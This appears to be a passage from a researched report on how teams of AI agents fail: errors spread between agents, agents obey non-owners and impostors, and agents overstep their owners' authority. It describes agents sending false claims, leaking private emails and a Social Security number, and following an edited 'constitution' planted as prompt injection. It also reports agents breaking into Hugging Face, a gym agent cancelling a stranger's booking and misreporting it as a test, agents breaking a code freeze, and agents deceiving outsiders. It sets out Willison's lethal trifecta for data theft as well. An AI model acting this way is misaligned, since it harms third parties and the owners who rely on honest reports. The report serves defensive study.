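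Names are harder to screen for, because almost every legitimate email contains some. A check could have flagged the six names in Ash's post, but it would have needed data showing that the post was public and that the researchers had not consented. The attack on Shambaugh contained no obscenities, and much of it was opinion about his motives. A strict check might have stopped it, but might also have blocked an honest negative review.

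Plausible false claims usually get past a checker. "Heifer International validated" is polite and contains no private information, and charities do endorse software, so the checker needs to see Heifer's reply to know that the claim is false. Even that may not be enough, since Opus 4.1 had a record of the rejection and wrote the claim anyway. A checker that only compares the claim with the reply would probably do better, because it isn't also tasked with making the email persuasive.

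A promise such as an offer of free tickets is ordinary marketing language and becomes true if the company honours it, so a checker can only compare it with a record of what the company has authorised. In Meta's case, the only good way to check the technical advice would have been to try it on a test system.

Even a fairly accurate checker gives the owner a lot of work when false claims are rare. Suppose the firm sends 1,000 emails a month and 20 contain a false claim. If the checker catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, it flags 16 bad emails and 49 good ones, and lets four bad ones through. Three quarters of the flagged emails are fine, so the owner may soon start to approve flagged emails without reading them.

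### Checks on recipients and facts

The mail server can enforce a list of permitted recipients without understanding the message. The firm could limit its email agent to current customers, suppliers, and people who have sent an enquiry. Such a list would have stopped the email to Pike and nearly all of the autumn emails. It works only if the agent can't send email from another account. Willison notes that an agent with unrestricted use of a browser could open a free email account elsewhere, which is one reason he accepts that AI Village also needed written instructions.

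Binksmith's rule, that agents may email only people who contacted them first, needs care to implement in software. A program that checks only whether an address has sent the agent a message would add van Rossum to the permitted list because he replied "Stop". Heifer's two rejections would have the same effect. The software should not count replies to the agent's unsolicited emails as first contact, and it should permanently remove from the list anyone who objects.

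Public posts have no list of recipients to check, so permission to post on a forum or blog should be separate from permission to send email. An agent that only has to analyse a question doesn't need permission to post. Meta's agent could have saved its answer as a private draft that only the engineer could publish.

To control the content of messages, the firm can keep a table of approved facts, listing prices, current discounts, delivery areas and the names of customers who have agreed to act as references. The agent writes the general text and chooses an offer by its code, and the software inserts the exact wording. Offers the firm hasn't approved, such as a free oven, have no code. The agent might still write such an offer in its own words, so the software also has to check for prices and percentages outside the inserted passages. Searching for the word "free" would catch SaaStr's ticket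 offer, but it would also flag harmless emails that end with "feel free to call".

Each fact also needs an expiry date. The entry for SaaStr's London event should have expired at the end of 2 December. The table can cover only what somebody has thought to include, so the agent should pass other questions to the staff, such as a restaurant asking whether an oven is safe to install beside a gas pipe.

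### Sending caps and delays

AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* describes six emails that one AI agent sent to the same person within a minute. A limit of one message per recipient per day would have stopped five of them. A separate cap on new recipients would limit how many people receive a message before someone intervenes. If a team of agents contacts r new people a day, and the first complaint takes d days to reach someone who can stop them, about r × d people will have received the message by then.

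The Christmas agents started on 22 December and read the first complaints on the 25th, by which time they had counted at least 118 acts. With a cap of five new recipients a day, they could have emailed only 15 people in those three days. The cap has to apply to the whole team, since ten agents with five each could contact 50 people a day. A cap also limits welcome and unwelcome messages alike. Pike was the third person Opus 4.5 wrote to on Christmas Day, so a cap of five would not have stopped the email to him.

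Delayed sending keeps messages in an outbox for a set time so the owner can cancel them. The kitchen-equipment firm's agents write their emails at 2 a.m., and few recipients need to read them before breakfast. If the server held the emails until 9 a.m., the owner could review them at 8. An urgent notice, such as a warning about a faulty oven, would need a way around the delay, preferably a call to a member of staff.

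A delay also lets the owner compare messages. Each of the Heifer claims looked plausible by itself, but a person who saw ten of the emails side by side would have read that the charity had found the tool valuable, tested it, adopted it and started deploying it worldwide, and would probably have asked to see the letter. The delay helps only if someone reviews the messages, so an owner who is often away should have the server discard unreviewed messages to new recipients when the delay ends, and send only the routine ones.

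To correct a false message, a firm needs to know who received which version. The server should store the text and recipient of every message in a log that the agent can't change. If an agent offers 40 restaurants an unauthorised discount, for example, the firm can use the log to tell those restaurants whether it will honour the offer, without writing to 900 others that never saw it.

All of these checks depend on an owner who wants them. *Laying it on thick* (Sloan, 2026) describes a sharp rise in promotional emails that appear to come from people who have told an AI to find 500 writers and send each a personal message from the sender's own account. Those owners would have no reason to set a low cap. MJ Rathbun's operator left the agent running after its attack on Shambaugh. In such cases, recipients have to protect themselves, and they can control only what they accept. Matplotlib's rule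 kept the agent's code out of the project, but the maintainers could not control what the agent published on its own blog.

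## How errors spread from one agent to another

In a team, an agent works largely from text that other agents wrote, and it often can't tell which parts they checked. One agent's mistake can therefore become the next agent's starting point. This happened in AI Village with the claim that Heifer International had "validated" a tool. A message from another agent can also correct a mistake.

### The channels between agents

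The kitchen-equipment firm's agents can influence each other through direct messages, which enter the recipient's context and may prompt it to act. The lead agent also relies on its subagents' summaries, which leave out the searches behind them. Mistakes in shared files and memory can reach agents that start work weeks later.

Agents can also share reusable instructions, such as a file explaining how to look up a restaurant. A mistake in these instructions can affect more customers than a single wrong address, because the agents repeat it each time they use the method. Suppose a subagent writes that an online directory is the best source of addresses, but its publisher updates it only once a year. All five research subagents would then collect out-of-date addresses while following their instructions correctly.

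### How a guess loses its uncertainty

Suppose a research subagent finds a forum post about an oven the firm sells. The subagent reports that one owner complained of a melted door seal and that it found no recall. The lead agent shortens this to "possible door-seal fault". The database agent has to fill in a yes-or-no field for safety problems and enters "yes". The email agent reads the field and tells 60 restaurants to stop using their ovens.

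No agent made anything up, but the lead agent's summary left out the search for a recall, the database field had no way to record uncertainty, and the email agent never saw the forum post. The firm could reduce the problem by storing a source link and a status such as "unconfirmed" with each finding, and by having the mail software block warnings based on unconfirmed findings.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a chain of agents estimating a probability. The later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

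Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled how a single false claim spreads through a team. They count an agent as having adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. Then

s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏ (1 − β s_j(t))],

where the product runs over the agents whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that a message from an agent relying on the claim leads its reader to adopt it, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round.

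If each agent reads k others, the expected number of agents holding the claim is multiplied by about 1 − δ + kβ each round while few agents hold it, so the claim spreads when kβ is greater than δ. For teams whose agents talk to each other without a central coordinator, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. If each agent in such a team reads three others, the factor is 1 − 0.025 + 1.11, or about 2.1, so the expected number of agents holding the claim roughly doubles each round at first.

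By the end, the claim had reached about 98 per cent of agents in those teams, 92 per cent in teams arranged as a chain, and all of them in teams with a central agent. The researchers planted these false claims, so the results show how far an error can spread, but not how often agents start one. Xie and colleagues also built software that traces each claim through the agents' messages and intervenes when a false one spreads. It kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs.

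Passing text along can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of agents on questions from ten fields. They did not plant any errors in the main experiment. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported or incorrect claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents may have removed or blurred some true statements.

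Each agent in those chains could read the original question and all the earlier answers. The firm's email agent saw only the word "yes", so it had nothing to correct.

### Agreement based on the same source

The firm might ask three research subagents for each address and accept any answer that at least two of them give. Suppose each is wrong 10 per cent of the time and, in the worst case, wrong agents always give the same wrong address. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the vote is wrong is

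3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 per cent.

Now suppose all three subagents use the same directory, which is wrong for 8 per cent of restaurants, and each misreads about 2 per cent of the correct entries. Each subagent is still wrong about 10 per cent of the time, but the vote is wrong about 8.1 per cent of the time, because all three give the same wrong answer whenever the directory is wrong. Adding seven more subagents that read the same directory would hardly reduce the error rate, but phoning the restaurant probably would.

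*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes making agent systems more reliable through redundancy and consensus. This can work well for mistakes the agents make separately, such as misreading a number, but less well for mistakes they share. Agents that run on the same model may make some of the same mistakes even when they read different pages.

Case Study 15 in *Agents of Chaos* shows two agents agreeing for the same weak reason. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the story, and one called their agreement "good redundancy". But they had checked the story by asking Andy's Discord account, and an impostor using that account would also have said he was Andy. Shapira and colleagues call this circular verification. Because both agents relied on the same check,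 the second agent's opinion added almost no evidence.

Discussion between agents can also remove a correct answer. In one case described in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, agents criticised each other's forecasts until the correct minority view disappeared. Collecting each agent's answer before it reads the others' answers would at least preserve a record of the disagreement.

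### The MAST study

The best-known attempt to classify failures in agent teams is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) from more than 150 traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each and came from five open-source systems working on tasks they were designed for, such as writing programs and solving maths problems.

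Six experts named the problems they saw and grouped similar ones, without starting from a fixed list of failures. To test the categories, three of them independently labelled the same five traces. Their agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After they rewrote, merged and split the definitions, agreement rose to 0.88. An AI judge built on OpenAI's o1 model then agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.77, and the researchers used it to label more traces, including some from two systems they had set aside.

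The April 2025 version of the study gives these shares of all the failures found. One run could contain several.

| Group | Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design (41.8%) | Disobeying the task specification | 11.0% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 0.5% |
| | Repeating steps | 17.1% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 3.3% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 9.8% |
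| Misalignment between agents (36.9%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.3% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 11.7% |
| | Drifting from the task | 7.2% |
| | Withholding information | 1.7% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 0.2% |
| | Acting against its own reasoning | 14.0% |
| Checking the result (21.3%) | Ending too early | 7.8% |
| | Missing or incomplete checks | 6.8% |
| | Incorrect checks | 6.7% |

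A later version with 1,642 traces gives similar shares for the three groups, at 44.2, 32.3 and 23.5 per cent.

Many of these failures don't involve one agent passing an error to another. For example, a single agent can repeat a step or drift from its task. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together account for under 2 per cent of the failures. Failures in checking matter more to how errors spread, because they let existing errors through.

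The shares also describe old systems. Most runs used GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, and the systems failed 41 to 87 per cent of their tasks, depending on the system and the test. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that its own list, which covers agents that serve different owners and keep separate contexts, has no counterpart to repeated steps, lost history or restarted conversations. Using an AI judge also adds some uncertainty. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several AI judges disagreed about why runs had failed, even though they received the same final answers and correct solutions.

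Cemri and colleagues suspect that better models won't be enough to remove these failures, because even capable people fail in a badly organised group. Their attempts to improve the agents' roles and organisation helped only partly, and one system, ChatDev, gained 15.6 per cent.

### Faults in the messages

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) looks directly at handovers and tests newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models. The researchers gave teams of agents 100 tasks involving shopping sites, site administration, Reddit, software repairs and office work. They dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages between agents, or replaced them with old ones, and compared each run with one in which they left the messages alone.

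The researchers organised the teams in three ways:

- In the Sequential design, a planner instructs a worker, a verifier checks the worker's evidence, and another agent makes the final decision.
- In the Hierarchical design, a supervisor gives the worker its task, then checks the evidence and decides.
- The Flat design is the same as the Sequential one, except that the worker also sends its evidence directly to the agent that decides.

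Of 15,882 runs with a fault, 80.2 per cent failed. Those failures include tasks the agents would have failed anyway, and some runs that gave the right answer without the required evidence. Of the tasks that the same team had completed without a fault, the Sequential and Hierarchical teams failed about 97 per cent, and the Flat teams failed 37 to 62 per cent, depending on the model.

About a fifth of the failures with complete records were silent, meaning the agents carried on without any immediate sign of trouble. Among failures caused by incomplete messages, 76.2 per cent were silent. None were silent when the worker's evidence failed to arrive or missed its deadline, because the missing message revealed the problem. An incomplete message is harder to notice, and in one run the verifier accepted evidence that lacked three required fields.

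The direct route in the Flat design helped only with faults that occurred after the worker had produced its evidence. When the researchers blocked the worker's message to the verifier, Flat teams succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than other teams, because a second copy still reached the deciding agent by the direct route. When the fault came earlier, the difference was under one percentage point, because both routes carried the same damaged information.

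Changing the model rescued at most 4.5 per cent of failed runs, while changing to the Flat design rescued between 19 and 27 per cent. This supports Cemri and colleagues' view that organisation matters, but the support is weaker than it looks, because even an excellent model can't use evidence it never receives, and none of the three models was among the strongest available in late 2026.

MAST describes failures that arose naturally in older systems, while Zhou and colleagues show what happens after someone introduces a fault into a newer one. The failure rates in these studies don't measure how often messages between agents go wrong in ordinary use.

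### Agents that teach, mislead and warn each other

In *Agents of Chaos*, agents passed both useful and harmful information through the same channels. In Case Study 9, a researcher asked Doug, an agent that had learned to download academic papers, to teach another agent, Mira. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked its requests. Mira reported exactly what had gone wrong, Doug suggested another address for the site, and the download worked. Doug's wrong assumptions about Mira's machine did little harm because Mira could test each instruction immediately.

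In Case Study 10, the attacker was Negev, a researcher who didn't own the agent Ash. He persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but Negev could still edit the text. He added "holidays" with special rules, and on one of them Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

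Ash then sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being told to, and explained the document's purpose. Shapira and colleagues don't report that Jarvis followed the rules. If Jarvis had, Negev could have changed the behaviour of both agents by editing one page. An owner can reduce this risk by letting agents load shared instructions only from a fixed copy the owner has approved.

In Case Study 11, Natalie Shapira pretended to be Ash's owner and invented an emergency. She said a man called Haman Harasha was threatening to harm people, and asked Ash to warn as many people and agents as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list and tried to post on Moltbook, but couldn't because its account was temporarily suspended. Within minutes, several researchers asked Shapira about the message.

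The case is better evidence that one agent will spread an accusation than that other agents will believe it, because the reported reactions came from people. Repetition would still be dangerous, because a reader who received the accusation from five agents might have thought it well supported when all five were repeating the same invented story.

Agents also stopped harmful messages and warned each other. In Case Study 12, a researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system update containing hidden instructions for other agents. The agent decoded the instructions, recognised that they would spread false information, and refused to post them.

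In Case Study 16, Shapira separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When their owner later reminded them to check their email, they posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug recognised the request in Mira's summary and warned that it looked like an attempt to learn about their file systems. Mira agreed to refuse such requests in future.

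Doug's warning was useful because Doug had received the same request and knew something Mira didn't, but the warning came after Mira had moved the file. The agents adopted a new policy based mainly on Doug's interpretation, so a mistaken warning might have spread just as easily and made both refuse legitimate work.

### OpenAI's test agents

In August 2026, OpenAI published its investigation of how agents in its test systems gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. BetaKit's *How did 1,200 OpenAI agents go rogue?* (2026) reports that the incident involved 1,200 agents and tens of thousands of messages, and that nobody had explicitly told the agents to break in. Agents left messages that later agents found and used. Information Age's *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that these messages "started to influence each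 other's behaviour and reasoning".

Checking messages for accuracy can stop a wrong address from spreading, but it would not have been enough in OpenAI's tests, where agents passed on information that helped others go beyond what OpenAI had authorised. An owner also has to consider what the agents could do with the information. OpenAI had weakened some safeguards for the tests, and the incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary teams of agents behave this way. But it shows that testing agents one at a time can miss what they do once they can build on each other's discoveries.

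### When another agent catches the error

Adding agents reduces errors when one of them can learn something the others don't know and can stop the work if it finds a problem. Otherwise, the extra agents are likely to repeat errors and make them look better supported.

The checker needs independent evidence, because in the October 2026 study forwarding altered evidence again preserved the mistake, while fetching the evidence again from its source could correct it. Zhou and colleagues tested this on Reddit tasks with software that examined the worker's evidence and fetched it again if anything was missing or inconsistent. Success rose from 44 to 78 per cent for incomplete messages and from 33 to 78 per cent for altered ones, matching the rate without faults. In another test, fetching the evidence again only when a check failed took two fewer web requests per faultless run than fetching it every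 time.

The checker also needs to be able to inspect the system directly. An agent that read only Ash's report about the secret email would have had no reason to doubt it, but one that could open the mailbox would have found the email still there. The firm's checker should look up the customer's record in the database instead of asking the database agent whether the update worked.

A checker with access can still reach the wrong conclusion. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST categories to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checks appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones, the largest gap for any type of failure. Some of that gap may arise because failed runs contain more errors for a checker to miss. Bad checking can also go unnoticed when the final result is good. In one of Zhou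 and colleagues' tests, every Flat run with a fault succeeded, but in 97 per cent of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence.

Finally, the checker needs authority to stop the work. In the experiment on endless conversations, Ash correctly noticed that Flux was confused about its own messages, but did nothing about it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each part of a system can't replace checking the whole, and that the results have to reach someone who can act on them. At the firm, the harness could hold every safety warning email until a checker has compared it with the manufacturer's recall list. If the checker objects, the email should stay unsent even if the lead agent disagrees.

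Even a well-designed check can't recover evidence that no agent can reach. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted every route the evidence could take, none of the 18 protected runs in either the Sequential or the Flat design succeeded. If the firm's agents can find only a single forum post about the oven, they should report that to the owner, who can call the manufacturer.

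## Whose instructions agents follow and when they exceed them

An agent's owner has authority over it, but the model receives the owner's requests as text in its context, just as it receives web pages, database fields and strangers' emails. It has to infer whose instructions to follow.

An agent at the kitchen-equipment firm could obey the wrong person. For example, a restaurant might email to ask who else has bought a certain oven, and the email agent might reply with the customer list. In a prompt injection, the false instruction comes from something the agent reads, such as a web page. An agent can also overreach without any outsider's involvement, by pursuing the owner's goal in a way the owner never authorised. If the owner asks when a delivery will arrive, the lead agent might find a supplier's password in an old email and log in to the supplier's system to check.

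A check on who sent each message would stop the email agent from obeying the restaurant, but it would not prevent the login, because the owner made that request. The categories can overlap. The "constitution" that Negev persuaded Ash to adopt began as a request from a non-owner and became prompt injection when Negev edited the linked document.

### Why a message can't prove who sent it

Developers label the standing instructions, the user's messages and the tool results differently, and train models to give the standing instructions more weight. This makes a model more likely to ignore a command in a web page but doesn't guarantee that it will, because the model processes the labels and the page as one sequence of tokens. Shapira and colleagues conclude that an agent can't reliably authenticate an instruction this way. OpenClaw's system prompt names the owner, but the model can't verify that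 a given message came from that person.

Shapira and colleagues found that the agents they studied tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most forcefully. They blame the lack of a "stakeholder model", a representation of whom the agent serves, who else is talking to it and whom its actions may affect.

### Requests from non-owners

In Case Study 2 of *Agents of Chaos*, non-owners asked agents to run commands, list and move files, and hand over data. Some had no connection with the lab, and no owner had introduced them. The agents complied with most requests that didn't look harmful, even when the work didn't benefit their owners.

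Ash made the largest disclosure. Aditya, a researcher who did not own it, rejected its suggestions for fixing a problem with lost emails and accused it of breaching privacy. Ash apologised. Aditya then said that time was running out and asked for a table of all emails since the previous day. Ash gave him 124 records, mostly unrelated to him, with senders' addresses and subject lines. When he asked for the text as well, it sent him the contents of nine emails unrelated to him.

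An agent named Doug was suspicious of a request to arrange a meeting between Aditya and its owner. It refused, but revealed the owner's private email address while handling the request.

Case Study 3 tested whether an agent would recognise sensitive information that nobody had marked as secret. The researchers gave Jarvis a fictional owner and filled the mailbox with ordinary messages, some of which contained a Social Security number, bank details and medical information. Jarvis had declined to send some of this material during setup, so the researchers sent it by hand.

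Aditya then approached Jarvis with an invented project and an urgent deadline. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when he asked for whole emails, it returned them with the number and the bank details unredacted. It had first listed six emails, and when he asked it to check for omissions, it found all 18 conversations from the period.

Jarvis seems to have judged each request by how sensitive it sounded. It should have checked whether Aditya had any right to read the mailbox, which did not depend on whether he requested one number or a whole email. An agent that checked this first would not have needed to recognise every sensitive detail.

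### A familiar name in a new channel

Some requests are proper only if they come from the owner, so an impostor can gain a lot by posing as the owner. In Case Study 8, a non-owner repeatedly asked Ash for information about other users. Ash treated the requests as suspicious and referred the person to its owner, Chris. The non-owner then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected that the account's user ID, which does not change with the display name, did not match Chris's, and refused.

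The non-owner then opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name. In that channel, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its own earlier suspicions. It accepted the name and began to carry out the impostor's orders, which included shutting down, deleting the files that held its memory and operating rules, and giving someone else administrative access.

Ash could evidently use the ID to detect an impostor, but it did so only when the conversation already contained something suspicious. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions. That would help on Discord, but agents also receive messages through services without permanent IDs. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one of them found this gap, so a few failed attempts would have been poor evidence that the agent was safe.

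### Manipulation that failed

Agents resisted some determined attempts to manipulate them. In Case Study 12, an agent refused a researcher's request to spread a fake system update. The researcher then hid instructions in an image, typed commands that supposedly switched off the agent's safety settings, and wrapped requests in labels claiming administrator authority. The agent refused more than 14 variations of the last approach, replying that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". This is the right principle, and it also applies to display names.

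In Case Study 13, an agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email. The researcher had proposed using her own address and said nobody would be hurt. The agent had no proof that the address was hers, and it kept refusing when she described the request as an exercise.

In Case Study 14, Aditya, who had already obtained the emails from Jarvis, claimed that one of them contained a wrong bank account number and asked Jarvis to correct the stored message. Jarvis refused to go around the normal email interface, although it shared storage with the mail server and may well have been able to reach the file. Aditya was a stranger with no more authority to read the mail than to change it. Jarvis probably refused only the second request because tampering with a record looks more suspicious than reading one.

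In Case Study 15, a researcher falsely reported a stolen account. When Doug and Mira rejected the claim, he offered a photograph and answers to personal questions. Doug objected that this would let him "define what counts as proof". The reasoning is sound, but an owner who really had lost the account would have had no way to regain control. Owners need to set up a recovery method with the agent's software beforehand, such as a call to a known telephone number.

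In Case Study 16, Doug refused to move the file, but Mira moved it. Mira said it had trusted the research context more. Both agents ran on the same model, so the choice of model alone did not determine whom an agent obeyed. These were single trials, and Shapira and colleagues did not record every failed attempt. They warn that one refusal doesn't mean the attack can't work.

### The lethal trifecta

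A non-owner who talks to an agent is at least visible. With prompt injection, the agent may read hostile text while doing exactly the work its owner asked for. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the combination that lets an attacker steal data this way:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted text, meaning anything an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out

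An agent that follows instructions in untrusted text can leak the data it has access to through any channel that sends information out. Besides email, these channels include any request to a web server, even one to load an image, and links that the agent gives a person to click.

Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where a user persuades a model to produce something its developer forbids. A firm may not care if a chatbot embarrasses its maker, but prompt injection makes the firm's own agent act against it. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this weakness. The vendors fixed most of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. They can't do that for an owner who connects tools from different suppliers. OpenClaw is built to connect such tools, and an expert quoted in The Star's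 *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) says OpenClaw has all three parts.

Willison wrote in June 2025 that there was "a very good chance" a model would obey an instruction planted in a web page. The strongest models have improved since then, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the contest mentioned earlier, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 200 succeeds is

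1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Suppose the kitchen-equipment firm replaces its shared administrator credential with a narrower one for each agent. The three parts of the trifecta would then be distributed across the agents as follows.

| Agent | Private data | Untrusted text | Way to send information out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research subagents | None beyond their briefs | Web pages | Web requests |
| Database agent | Customer records | Notes copied from customers' messages | None |
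| Email agent | Customers' messages and details | Incoming email | Outgoing email |

The email agent has all three permissions by itself. Anybody can write to it, it can read other customers' messages, and it can reply to anyone. The other agents can combine these permissions without any one of them needing all three. A research subagent might include hostile text from a web page in its summary. If the lead agent acts on that text, the database agent supplies the customer records and another subagent sends them out in a web request.

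The shared credential leaves the firm worse off because each research subagent can open the customer database directly. An attacker needs only one successful injection to reach the database, without going through any other agent.

The trifecta is a test for data theft, but an agent can fail badly without meeting all three of its conditions. Ash's impostor had files deleted without needing a way to send information out. Jarvis gave away private emails in reply to a polite request that contained no hidden text.

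### The gym waiting list

In April 2026, an Australian man called Andrew asked an OpenClaw agent to get him places in his gym's popular morning classes. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026). It found that the booking software would accept reservations months beyond the normal limit, and booked him in.

Andrew then asked the agent whether it could also move him up a waiting list. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent found that the software did not check whether users were entitled to cancel a booking. It removed the person in first place, told Andrew it had "tested this", and reported that he had moved from fourth to third. When he asked it to put the person back, it said it couldn't.

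The story, which ABC News published in August, depends heavily on Andrew's account. Many readers doubted him because he works for a company that sells AI products to businesses. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security agency, issued advice the next day, but the advice cites the ABC report and mentions no investigation by the agency (ASD, 2026).

If the account is right, no attacker was involved and the agent acted only for its owner. But Andrew could move up only if somebody ahead of him left the list or lost their place, so his request was less harmless than it sounds. Unless the gym had a procedure for moving him up, the agent should have answered no. Instead, it ran its "test" on a real member's place, apparently without first checking that it could reverse the result.

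The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes more serious overreach in its *Incident Report* (2026). During a summer cyber-security evaluation, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations outside the test and tried to deceive some of them. AISI found no resulting harm.

### Why agents overreach

One explanation is that owners give unclear instructions. Andrew never told the agent to leave other members' bookings alone, and few people would think to. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about programming, where users rarely list what is off-limits and the agent has to infer it. AISI had not specifically told its agents to leave real people alone either, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training.

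Clearer instructions would surely prevent some overreach, but not all of it. Lemkin's code freeze was about as clear as an instruction can be, and Replit's agent broke it. AISI found that a faulty prompt had led some of its agents to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, but others exceeded their task even when they had what they needed to solve it as intended.

Agents also appear to miss an obvious clue about the limits of their authority, which is whether exceeding them would hurt someone. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) compared 91 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, going beyond the owner's authorisation directly harmed someone's safety or privacy, and in the other it did not. Agents overstepped at similar rates in both. An agent that was trying to infer unstated limits should have held back more often when somebody would be hurt.

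A second explanation is that developers train agents partly by rewarding completed tasks. If the reward reflects Andrew's better place on the list but not the stranger's loss, training reinforces whatever method gets him there. Training may also help explain why agents obey non-owners. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness made Ash easier to push into larger and larger concessions when Alex said he was upset.

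*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* offers some support for this explanation. Agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of its tasks. GLM 5.3 completed almost all of them and had the three highest rates of completing a task while exceeding its authorisation, up to 24.8 per cent. But a model that finishes more tasks will also finish more of those in which it overstepped. Gemini 3.8 Flash fits the explanation less well, because it overstepped without finishing the task in up to 4.9 per cent of runs and often kept exploring the system instead of completing its work.

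Newer training has not clearly solved the problem. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from leading developers would usually reject behaviour like the gym agent's. But in September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This increase is consistent with the training explanation, but successive models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the reward's effect.

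The gym's software let one member cancel another's place, and an ordinary access check on the server would have blocked the agent's request. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that AI had not created the flaw but had found it faster than a person would. The missing check explains how the agent could harm a stranger, but it doesn't explain why the agent tried to cancel someone else's place. Most people who noticed the flaw would presumably not have used it.

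### What would tell the explanations apart

A researcher could build an imitation of the booking site and run the same agent on it several hundred times, changing one condition at a time. The count should separate attempts to cancel another member's place from successful cancellations, because a server check could prevent the harm by blocking every cancellation without making the agent try any less often.

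To test for unclear instructions, the researcher could add a sentence forbidding any change to other people's bookings. If the agent made 40 attempts in 200 runs without the sentence and four with it, unclear instructions would account for most of the attempts. If the number stayed near 40, they would account for few. *Overeager Coding Agents* points out that once the prompt states the boundary, the test measures whether the agent follows a sentence rather than whether it can work out the boundary for itself. A further set of runs should therefore leave the sentence out and supply only the clues a person would have, such as the name of the member who holds the place.

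The task also needs a permitted solution. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, and moving up a waiting list may have been impossible for Andrew's agent. Each of the 648 test cases in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) includes an allowed route that works but takes effort, and a tempting shortcut that exceeds the agent's authorisation. An agent that takes the shortcut can't be excused for lack of an alternative. On the imitation site, the allowed route might be a later class with free places.

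The effect of training is harder to isolate, because doing so requires two copies of one model that differ only in what training rewarded. Training would reward one copy for any completed booking, but withhold the reward from the other whenever it interfered with someone else's booking. If the second copy overstepped much less on unfamiliar tasks, the difference in rewards would be a likely cause. Only someone able to train the model can run this comparison, so outside researchers have had to compare finished models.

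Recording what an agent does after a server refuses its request would also help. Some agents may report the refusal and stop, but OpenAI's test agents persisted through setbacks before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that researchers unknowingly wiped the message board the agents had been using, and that within two days the agents had found another way to communicate. If the gym agent behaved like that, a check on cancellations would protect the waiting list, but the agent might then look for a gap elsewhere in the booking system.

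## How often these failures happen

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of harmful actions and a count of everything the agents did. Incident lists count only the harmful actions, so they can show that a failure occurs but not how often. Red-team studies such as *Agents of Chaos* show which failures people can provoke when they try hard to. Benchmarks run agents many times on the same tasks, which gives a failure rate for those tasks under those conditions. A real-world rate requires records from ordinary use that count every run or action.

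Test conditions can differ greatly from those in an office. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the UK's AI Security Institute turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber-security filters before the summer evaluation in which agents acted against real outsiders. It wanted to measure the most the systems could do. A firm that leaves those filters on can't estimate its own risk from the result.

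### METR's catalogue

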